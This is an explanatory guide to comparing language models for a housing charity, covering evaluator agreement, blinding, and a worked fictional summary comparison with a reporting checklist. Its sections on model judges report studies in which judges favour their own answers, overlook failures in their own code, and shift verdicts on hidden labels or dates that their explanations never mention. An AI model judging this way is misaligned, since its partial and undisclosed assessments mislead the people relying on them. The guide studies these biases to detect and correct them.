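Using several evaluators reduces the influence of any one person's taste. If one caseworker likes brisk letters and another likes warm ones, their preferences partly cancel out. But a bias they share doesn't cancel out. If three caseworkers have all heard that A is the best model and add 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 marks to its letters, A's average score will be 0.5 marks too high. The evaluators should record their verdicts separately before discussing them, because otherwise the first or most senior person to speak can set everyone's expectations.

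The charity should measure how often its evaluators agree separately for each pair of models, because the overall rate can be high even when they often disagree about one pair. Suppose two caseworkers judge all three pairs on 40 prompts. They agree on 39 of the comparisons between A and C, 38 of those between B and C, and 24 of those between A and B. They therefore agree on 101 of the 120 comparisons (84%), but on only 60% of those between A and B.

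Some of that agreement is luck. If each caseworker prefers A half the time and neither calls a tie, they would agree on 50% of the prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A against B, chance-corrected agreement is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Including the baseline makes the two evaluators look reliable even though they barely agree about the frontier models.

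The same caution applies to Contra Labs, which reports a correlation of 0.94 between designers' ratings of the models and scores from a detailed set of design criteria. The win rates on its leaderboard range from 12% to 90%, and two sets of scores can correlate strongly over such a wide range even if they disagree about the leading models.

Low agreement between evaluators is normal for AI answers. Wu's participants agreed with the existing verdicts on the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, and the researchers who built that dataset had agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time. To find out why two caseworkers disagree, the charity can ask them which criterion decided each verdict. If one keeps choosing the warmer letter and the other the more complete one, neither is wrong, and the charity has to decide which quality it cares about more. If they disagree about whether a letter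 states the sum, one of them has misread it. Two caseworkers may also agree because they both know which letter came from the famous model, so high agreement doesn't prove that the comparison was fair.

Different evaluators may suit different parts of the task. A housing adviser can check the deadlines and legal claims, while tenants can better judge whether they understand the letter and would sign it. Experience with AI seems less important. In *When AI Gives Advice*, the experts' ratings varied little with how much they had used language models.

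Evaluators should declare their interests before they start, such as working for a developer, owning its shares, or having recommended a model to the charity. Declaring an interest warns readers about a possible bias but doesn't remove it, and blinding removes only part of it. Someone who wants A to win can still choose prompts that suit A, or quietly ask it for a second letter when the first is poor. So anyone with a stake in the result shouldn't choose or run the prompts, even if somebody else judges the output.

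The best evaluator is often someone with no other part in the project. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed 125 trials in which some people involved knew who was getting which treatment. When independent assessors judged the outcome, 71% of the trials reported blinding them, compared with 24% when the patients' own doctors or carers judged it. Only 17% of the trials relied on independent assessors. The charity could use a caseworker from another office who had no say in buying A and who would need only the criteria and the numbered letters.

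## Language models as judges: favouring their own answers and reacting to names

If no caseworker is free, the charity can ask a language model to judge the letters. The charity will want a highly capable judge, but A and B are two of the most capable models, and many of the others come from the same developers. If the charity picks A, A will be choosing between its own letter and B's.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than other judges rate them. It does the most harm when the real gap between models is small, as it is between A and B. But a judge that puts its own answer first isn't necessarily biased, because that answer may be the best. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked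 Opus first overall.

### Answer Rank Bias

To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model's own judge

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive figure means the model's own judge ranked the answer closer to the top than the other judges did. Every judge ranks the same text, so the quality of the answer does not affect the figure.

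Suppose A, B and C each rank all three deposit letters, with the names hidden:

| Judge | Rank of A's letter | Rank of B's letter | Rank of C's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A and C give B's letter an average rank of 2 and B ranks it 1, so B's Answer Rank Bias is 2 − 1, or +1. C's is 3 − 3, or 0. A's is 1.5 − 1, or +0.5, even though A and C rank the letters identically. B ranks its own letter above A's, which worsens the average rank A's letter gets from the other models and makes A look biased too.

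The charity can avoid this problem by taking the average from two or three outside judges, which wrote none of the letters being compared. If they rank the letters A, B, C, A's figure falls to 0 and B's stays at +1. One prompt is still weak evidence, so the charity should average the figure over all its prompts. Even then, if the outside judges always put A's letter first, A's figure can't rise above 0, however biased A is.

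### Eight models ranking one another

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used 620 questions from practising US doctors. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers, shown in random order and without names. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked them (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26; the maximum possible difference is seven). All eight models favoured their own answers, but by very different amounts.

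| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Marks for its own answers, compared with other judges' (0–5 scale) | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
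| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Comparing marks alone would have hidden some of the judges' preference for their own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above nearly all the other models' answers, probably because it marked every model strictly. Counting wins would have missed this preference in the Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest and rarely won even when Qwen was the judge. The other judges already gave Opus's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so Opus could move them up by only about one position. It moved them up by 0.97.

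The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' verdicts, so any one judge may have been right about its own answers and the other seven wrong. But they can't all have been right. The positions in a ranking of eight average 4.5, and each model judged its own answer once per question. If every judge had ranked the answers correctly, the ranks they gave their own answers would also have averaged 4.5. The win rates in the table imply an average of about 3.4. Whatever the correct order was, the judges placed their own answers about 1.1 positions too high. (Answer Rank Bias gives a slightly larger figure, 1.22, for the same reason that A's figure was too high in the example with three letters.)

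This doesn't show why the judges favoured their own answers. A model that has learned the wrong dose for a drug may give that dose in an answer and then, as a judge, miss the error. It would favour its own answer without recognising it as its own.

The bias changed little when the researchers varied the test. On 200 of the questions, they also showed the judges which model had written each answer, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. On 100 questions, they removed the five marking criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and the bias was 1.26. In a separate test with simulated consultations, the bias was smaller but still clear, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on the length of the conversation. The bias varied far less between medical specialties than between judges, so for the charity the choice of judge probably matters more than the kind of letter.

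### Why self-preference sometimes disappears

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found almost no self-preference when judges didn't know which model's work they were scoring. Each of the ten models chose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

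Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored its selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. After these changes, judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.06.

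The estimate was 0.18 with all ten judges, so leaving out two of them mattered. When the researchers kept all ten but let the size of the bias differ between judges, they again found no significant average bias. But the bias varied a lot from judge to judge, so an average near zero is a poor guide to the bias of the particular judge a charity might choose.

The judges did react when told whose selection they were scoring. In another experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. The labels also affected scores for full research proposals, but less consistently, raising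 overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 and lowering scores for feasibility.

These findings can fit with those of the medical study if judges respond to a model's writing style. A medical answer has phrasing, layout and reasoning that the model that wrote it may recognise or simply favour, while a list of prewritten sentences has no such style. Each model's choices did form a pattern, from which a simple program could identify the model about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. But Chae and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be too faint for a judge to notice.

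The main rival explanation is taste, meaning that each model writes what it considers good and then rewards the same qualities as a judge, without recognising its own work. The story experiment counts against this, because the models chose the elements they considered most useful and still didn't favour their own selections once the researchers had allowed for quality. But choosing prewritten sentences leaves much less room for taste than writing a full answer, and no room for shared factual errors. Recognition, taste and shared errors could all have contributed to the bias in the medical study.

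Showing names in the medical study slightly reduced the bias, which may seem odd if recognition matters. The judges may have already responded to the style, so the names added little. Or a model may lack information about which name is its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI models. GPT-4o nearly always matched its own name with the positive words on its public website, but it showed no preference through the developer interface, where no hidden instruction stated which model it was. Telling it that it was ChatGPT restored the preference, and telling it that it was a rival model reversed the preference. A label such as "your own answer" may therefore affect a judge more than a model's name does, though matching words is a very different task from judging letters.

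### File names and other labels

A name can reach a judge by accident, for instance if a colleague saves a letter as "deposit_Claude". *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) gave three current models four documents that Popov had written without AI and asked them to score the writing out of 10. Only the file name changed, crediting Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, one of two people, or nobody. Each judge scored every version 152 times.

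The judges didn't consistently favour their own names. On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored documents slightly higher under its own name than under a rival's, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them slightly lower, and no difference exceeded 0.1 points. The differences for single documents could be much larger. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the file name credited Claude rather than a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. The charity should therefore give the files neutral names.

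Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by AI models. Even under neutral file names, two of the three judges favoured their own family, GPT by 0.34 points and Gemini by 0.55, while Sonnet marked its own family down by 0.28. GPT and Sonnet gave texts from their own family only about 0.02 points more when the file name credited that family instead of a rival, and Gemini gave 0.16 more. This supports the idea that most of the bias comes from the text itself, so hiding the names is easy and worthwhile but won't remove it.

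Labels unrelated to a model's identity can also sway a judge. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, showed six judges pairs of answers to factual questions, with one answer labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date than when the labels were swapped. A recent date might be a sensible reason to trust a factual answer, but it is a poor reason to prefer a story, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points. The dates never appeared in either model's explanations.

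All six judges were old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave better. The risk still matters when C is last year's model, because a judge that sees C's release date could mark its answers down for its age. Asking the judge to explain its verdict is also a weak safeguard, because a judge can argue consistently for the wrong answer, just as people defended choices they hadn't made. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with those of human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People then read a sample of the judges' explanations and said which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the annotators, 87% of the explanations clearly supported the judge's verdict and only 2% the annotators'.

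### Whether a weaker judge can rank stronger models

If A and B are the best models available, an unrelated judge may be weaker than both. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested how much this matters, using questions with known answers. They had judges compare pairs of answers without seeing the correct ones, then ranked the models from the verdicts using the Bradley-Terry formula. On four of the five tests, the ranking put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order when the judge was the small open model gpt-oss-20b.

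The fifth test, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions. gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of them correctly, the lowest score of any model ranked. Its comparisons still put only 20% of the model pairs in the wrong order, when guessing would give 50%, so a judge can evidently compare answers that it couldn't have written. When it marked each answer separately as right or wrong, 38% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

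This is partly because weaker models also tend to write answers with more obvious flaws. Some kept repeating their answer instead of stopping. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to an answer, its chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. Such flaws help a judge tell C from A, but they probably help much less with A and B, because neither frontier model is likely to make such an obvious mistake.

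The same study found that correcting for self-preference barely changed the rankings. This is good evidence that self-preference does little harm when a judge ranks 10 or more models on questions with right answers. But the researchers kept only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, and a bias too small to reorder those models could still change the result of a close comparison between two letters.

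More capable models tend to judge better. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on pairs of answers in which one was objectively right. The smallest model chose the wrong answer 49% of the time, the middle one 43% and the largest 38%. The researchers also found fewer biases in the larger judges. But on a harder version of the test, which they built from the biases they had discovered, four out of five strong models did no better than guessing.

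The most accurate judge can also be the most partial. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, more often than any other judge. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure if it had written the code itself. GPT-5 made so few mistakes that this could be a small number of cases. Even so, the charity may have to choose between an expert judge that favours one of the models being compared and a less capable judge that doesn't.

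Ranking C last is so easy that it doesn't show whether a judge, human or model, can separate A from B or treat them fairly. The charity should therefore check the judge on A and B separately, or on pairs with a small planted fault.

### Choosing a judge or a panel

The simplest remedy is a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. Judges related to A or B are risky, though not always biased. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, and in nine of them the judge favoured its relative by 5 to 11 percentage points. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points and was 7 points less favourable to the older GPT-4's answers. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports smaller effects for judges assessing their smaller relatives. Gemma favoured its relative by 3.8 points and Llama by 2.6, while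 Qwen was biased against its relative by 2.8.

A judge from a different developer isn't necessarily independent either. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on one another's answers. Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other outside judges gives better evidence of independence than tracing the judge's origins. The charity can use Answer Rank Bias for this too, by treating A's answer as the "own" answer of any judge it suspects of favouring A.

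Averaging the scores from A and B as judges is fair only if both are equally biased towards their own answers. If A gives itself an extra 0.6 marks and B gives itself an extra 0.2, the average still favours A by 0.2. Equal biases are unlikely, since the medical study found a ninefold difference between the most and least biased judges.

A panel of judges from several families limits the influence of any one of them. Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of five judges, each from a different family. The panel was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though still some. The choice of judges also matters. If A, B and one outsider each have a vote, and A and B usually vote for their own answers, the outsider decides most of the close comparisons, and the charity gains little by paying for the other two.

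Panels also don't correct mistakes that their members share. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the combined vote of the five best judges agreed with people slightly less often than the best single judge did, and adding weaker judges lowered agreement further. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five judges chose the same verdict and the human annotators chose another. The charity should also keep a record of each judge's verdicts before combining them, because if four judges prefer B and only the judge related to A prefers A, the combined vote hides this sign of possible favouritism.

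### Rubrics, programs and people

A rubric replaces the general question of which letter is better with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the letter states the sum. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics than when judges compared two answers directly, but about the same amount as when judges marked each answer alone. Rubrics don't remove self-preference, even when the questions are objective. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it changed models' scores by up to 10 points. It affected questions about tone more than questions about accuracy.

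This is consistent with the medical study, in which removing the criteria made almost no difference. Those criteria were broad headings, and the judges ranked the answers by overall impression anyway. Narrow questions leave a judge less freedom but, like marks, can miss small differences. The charity can therefore use a rubric to check the facts and compare the letters side by side for everything else.

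The charity can check some criteria without a judge. A short program can count the words and check whether the letter includes the right sum, and it applies the same checks whichever model wrote the letter. But it can't tell whether the tone is suitable, and it can make mistakes, such as counting the date the tenancy ended as a deadline for a reply. Frontier models will often pass every check of this kind, so choosing between them still takes judgment.

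The charity should also have the caseworker judge a random sample of the letters without seeing the judge's verdicts, and use the disagreements to estimate how often the judge is wrong. This should be done separately for A and B. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using one correction for both models can point to the wrong winner with high apparent confidence.

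Suppose 80% of A's letters and 84% of B's are good enough to send. The judge passes 95% of the good letters from either model. It also passes 50% of A's bad letters, but only 10% of B's. It therefore passes 86% of A's letters and 81% of B's, which puts the wrong model ahead. The usual correction is

share of good letters = (share passed − pass rate for bad letters) / (pass rate for good letters − pass rate for bad letters)

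If the charity measures the judge's errors only on B's letters and uses them for both models, it gets 89% for A and 84% for B, which slightly widens A's false lead. If it uses A's own error rates for A, it gets (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 80%, which is right. But a sample of 40 letters from A would contain only about eight bad ones, so the 50% would be a rough estimate.

With 40 prompts, it may be easier to divide the work between the judge and the caseworker. The judge can handle the 80 comparisons with C, where the gaps are large and self-preference matters least. The caseworker can check about ten of those and spend the rest of the time on the 40 comparisons between A and B.

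## A worked comparison from question to report

This example and its results are fictional. A housing charity gets long technical reports from surveyors about damp, wiring and heating in tenants' homes, and wants a model to summarise them for caseworkers. Models A and B are frontier models from different developers, and the charity wants to know which writes better summaries.

C is an earlier model from a third developer. The charity stopped using it because its summaries often left out the conditions attached to a finding. When a report said the wiring was safe as long as nobody used the electric shower, C wrote that the wiring was safe. The charity most wants to avoid this kind of mistake, so including C helps check whether the evaluator notices it.

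The charity sets its rules before it has any summaries. The evaluator is a retired surveyor who volunteers for the charity and had no part in choosing the models. A colleague runs the models, hides their names and shuffles the summaries. For each pair, the surveyor picks the summary that a caseworker could more safely act on, or calls a tie. The significance tests leave out ties. The charity will treat A and B as equal only if the whole 95% interval for A's win rate lies between 40% and 60%.

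### Stage one: one report, six summaries from each model

The colleague gives all three models the same 40-page report on wiring and collects six summaries from each. To compare two models, the colleague pairs their summaries at random and uses each one once, which makes 18 pairs across the three comparisons. Comparing every summary by A with every summary by B would give 36 verdicts, but one unusually good summary could then win six times.

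| Comparison | Result | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 6 to 0 | 0.016 |
| B against C | 6 to 0 | 0.016 |
| A against B | 4 to 2 | 0.34 |

On this report, A and B both write better summaries than C, and the surveyor can see the difference. Two equally good models would often produce a result like the one for A against B. The charity didn't predict which of them would win, so the two-sided p-value of 0.69 is the fairer figure.

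Six pairs were unlikely to show a difference between A and B. Only a 6 to 0 result would have been significant, and a model that wins two-thirds of pairs would win all six just 9% of the time.

None of this shows how the models handle other reports. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "generalized accuracy" in its report AI 800-3 for how well a model would do on new items of the same kind. The charity needs more reports to estimate something similar.

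### Stage two: 60 reports, one summary each

The colleague draws 60 reports at random from the past year, and each model summarises each report once. The surveyor judges all 180 pairs.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 51 | 9 | 0 | 85% | 74% to 92% |
| B against C | 49 | 11 | 0 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| A against B | 33 | 21 | 6 | 61% | 48% to 73% |

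A simple way to calculate the interval is to add two wins to each model's total, which stops small samples from looking too precise. For A against B, that gives

(33 + 2) / (54 + 4) = 0.603

standard error = √(0.603 × 0.397 / 58) = 0.064

0.603 ± 1.96 × 0.064 = 0.48 to 0.73

The baseline check passes easily, so the surveyor can detect a weakness as large as C's across a range of reports. But the interval for A against B includes 50%, and the two-sided p-value is 0.13, so the charity can't conclude that A is better. It can't call the models equal either, because A's true win rate could be as high as 73%. A's two extra wins against C add almost no evidence, since they imply that A would beat B 56% of the time, with an interval from 33% to 77%.

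If 61% is A's true win rate, the charity would need about 160 decided comparisons to have an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test. With one tie in ten, that means about 175 reports. The charity should fix the new total in advance. If it adds a few reports at a time and stops as soon as A's lead becomes significant, each extra check raises the chance of a false positive.

Counting each tie as half a win made little difference here, putting A at 60% instead of 61%. It is still worth giving both figures, as *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) does. That study also used blind pairwise votes. It excluded ties from its tests, as preregistered, and also reported win rates with ties counted as half wins.

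### Stage three: the same summaries, a different judge

Judging 180 pairs took the surveyor several days, so the charity tries a language model from A's family as the judge for the 60 pairs from A and B. The judge doesn't see the models' names and reads each pair in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, the charity records a tie.

By the judge's verdicts, A wins 39 comparisons and loses 15, with 6 ties. That is 72% of decided comparisons, with an interval of 59% to 82% and a two-sided p-value of 0.0015. The charity would therefore report that A writes better summaries, whereas it would report no clear winner if it used the surveyor's verdicts on the same summaries.

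The two p-values make the evaluators look further apart than they are. Their verdicts on the 60 reports compare as follows:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Judge ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor prefers A | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| Surveyor prefers B | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Surveyor ties | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The judge was more favourable to A than the surveyor was on 14 reports (9 + 2 + 3) and more favourable to B on 7 (4 + 2 + 1). If neither evaluator leaned towards A more than the other, a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time. The judge's preference for models related to itself is a plausible explanation for its verdict, but these figures don't prove it.

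### Which verdict to trust

The surveyor could be wrong. A tired reader could miss a condition on page 31 of a report, and the judge might catch it, so the charity needs evidence that doesn't depend on either of them.

Other judges are one source of evidence. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare answers from all four. Checking only how much more each judge supported its own family made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

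Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge, as Answer Rank Bias does. Every model family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for blind human verdicts on the same answers didn't reduce the effect.

The charity can do the same by giving the 60 pairs to two judges from unrelated families:

| Evaluator | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's win rate, with ties as half |
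|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor | 33 | 21 | 6 | 60% |
| Judge from A's family | 39 | 15 | 6 | 70% |
| Unrelated judge 1 | 34 | 20 | 6 | 62% |
| Unrelated judge 2 | 31 | 23 | 6 | 57% |

A does about 11 points better with the judge related to it than with the two unrelated judges, whose average is close to the surveyor's figure. The 39 to 15 result therefore looks inflated, though 60 reports give only a rough estimate of the difference.

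The choice of judge doesn't always matter this much. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used pairwise verdicts to predict the performance of 16 newer models, and the main results didn't depend on which of three strong judges it used. But it measured the average error over many models, and that average can stay the same while the verdict on one close pair changes.

The charity can also test the judge on pairs with a known answer. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) chose its judge this way, from a model family unrelated to the models it was testing. The judge got 70%, 60% and 65% right on three sets of pairs, which the paper calls clearly above chance. But the 60% came from only 20 pairs, and a judge guessing at random would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time. On 20 pairs, a judge needs at least 15 right to beat chance convincingly.

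The charity can do this by deleting one condition from copies of an equal number of A's and B's summaries. If the judge misses more deletions in A's summaries than in B's, it is probably too lenient towards A. A judge that catches deletions equally well in both could still favour A's style when neither summary has an obvious fault.

Finally, the charity can ask a second surveyor to settle the 13 pairs on which the first surveyor and the judge chose opposite winners. The second surveyor can consult the original reports, but doesn't know which model wrote which summary or how the others voted. In this example, the second surveyor agrees with the first on 10 of the 13. That favours the first surveyor's verdict, though chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 9% of the time.

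These checks support the charity's plan to treat the surveyor's verdict as the main result. The judge could still help if the charity extends the test to 175 reports. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), correcting an accurate judge's verdicts with a human-labelled sample can give more precise results than human verdicts alone.

### The report

The charity's report might read:

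> We tested whether model A or B better summarises surveyors' reports. We included C, an earlier model that often omits conditions, to check that our evaluator could detect a known weakness. Each model summarised the same 60 randomly chosen reports once, at default settings, on 3 November 2026. A retired surveyor with no stake in the choice compared the summaries in pairs, without model names. A beat C 51–9 and B beat C 49–11. A beat B 33–21 with 6 ties, winning 61% of decided comparisons (95% interval 48–73%). This result doesn't establish either that A is better or that the two are equal. A model judge from A's family favoured A 39–15, and two unrelated model judges gave A smaller leads. The appendix lists versions, prompts, summaries and verdicts.

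Some published comparisons state their limits just as carefully. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* put 61 health questions to five chatbots. It found no overall difference in safety, but concludes that the results don't establish equal safety or a stable ranking.

### A checklist for readers

Several organisations have published advice on what such a report should include. The most general is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed checklist for tests of whether models could help people misuse chemistry or biology, and much of it applies to other tests. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) sets a minimum standard for tests of software engineering tools.

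| What to report | In the charity's example | Guidance that asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions and settings | Exact versions, default settings and the date | ISED, McCaslin and colleagues, *SafeLLM4SE* |
| Prompts | The instruction, and how the charity chose the 60 reports | ISED |
| Number of answers | One per model for each report | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Reason for the baseline | C often omits conditions | McCaslin and colleagues |
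| Blinding | Names hidden and summaries shuffled | Not listed |
| Evaluators and their interests | A retired surveyor with no stake; a judge from A's family; two unrelated judges | ISED for interests, McCaslin and colleagues for who the graders were |
| All three comparisons | 51–9, 49–11 and 33–21 | Not listed |
| Ties | 6, left out of the test | Not listed |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals | ISED, McCaslin and colleagues, *SafeLLM4SE* |

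The three gaps probably exist because this guidance mainly covers tests that score each model separately, often with a program or an answer key. Such tests have no pairs to shuffle or ties to count. A separate NIST document lists as an open question how testing several models should differ from testing one. For tests that produce scores, Miller suggests reporting the difference between two models' scores with its own confidence interval, which is closer to what the charity needs than two separate scores.

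The published guidance also covers points this checklist leaves out. If a language model judged the answers, ISED asks for that model's version and prompt. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government evaluators, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report any notable disagreement about what the results mean, so the charity has good reason to mention the judge's verdict even though it trusts the surveyor's more.

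Asking for the number of answers also reveals a weakness in the charity's test. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, warns against treating a single run as proof of reliable performance. With one summary per report, the charity can estimate how often A beats B, but can't tell whether A always struggles with the same reports or fails unpredictably. If A always fails on heating reports, a caseworker can read those in full, but unpredictable failures are harder to guard against.

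*SafeLLM4SE* asks for the date and time of each run because models change. Models also become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found in August 2026 that ten of the fifteen models it names could no longer be queried. If the charity keeps every summary, another surveyor can still check the verdicts when C is no longer available.

ISED recommends keeping part of a test private, because developers may train later models on anything public. The charity also has to protect tenants' privacy. Instead of publishing every prompt, it could publish the instruction and a few anonymised reports, describe how it chose the rest, and let an outside reviewer see the full set.

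In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a model setting. They also note that evaluators have rarely adopted long reporting forms, and their own system accepts partly completed records. A charity short of time should at least publish the exact model versions, the three sets of wins, losses and ties, and who did the judging.
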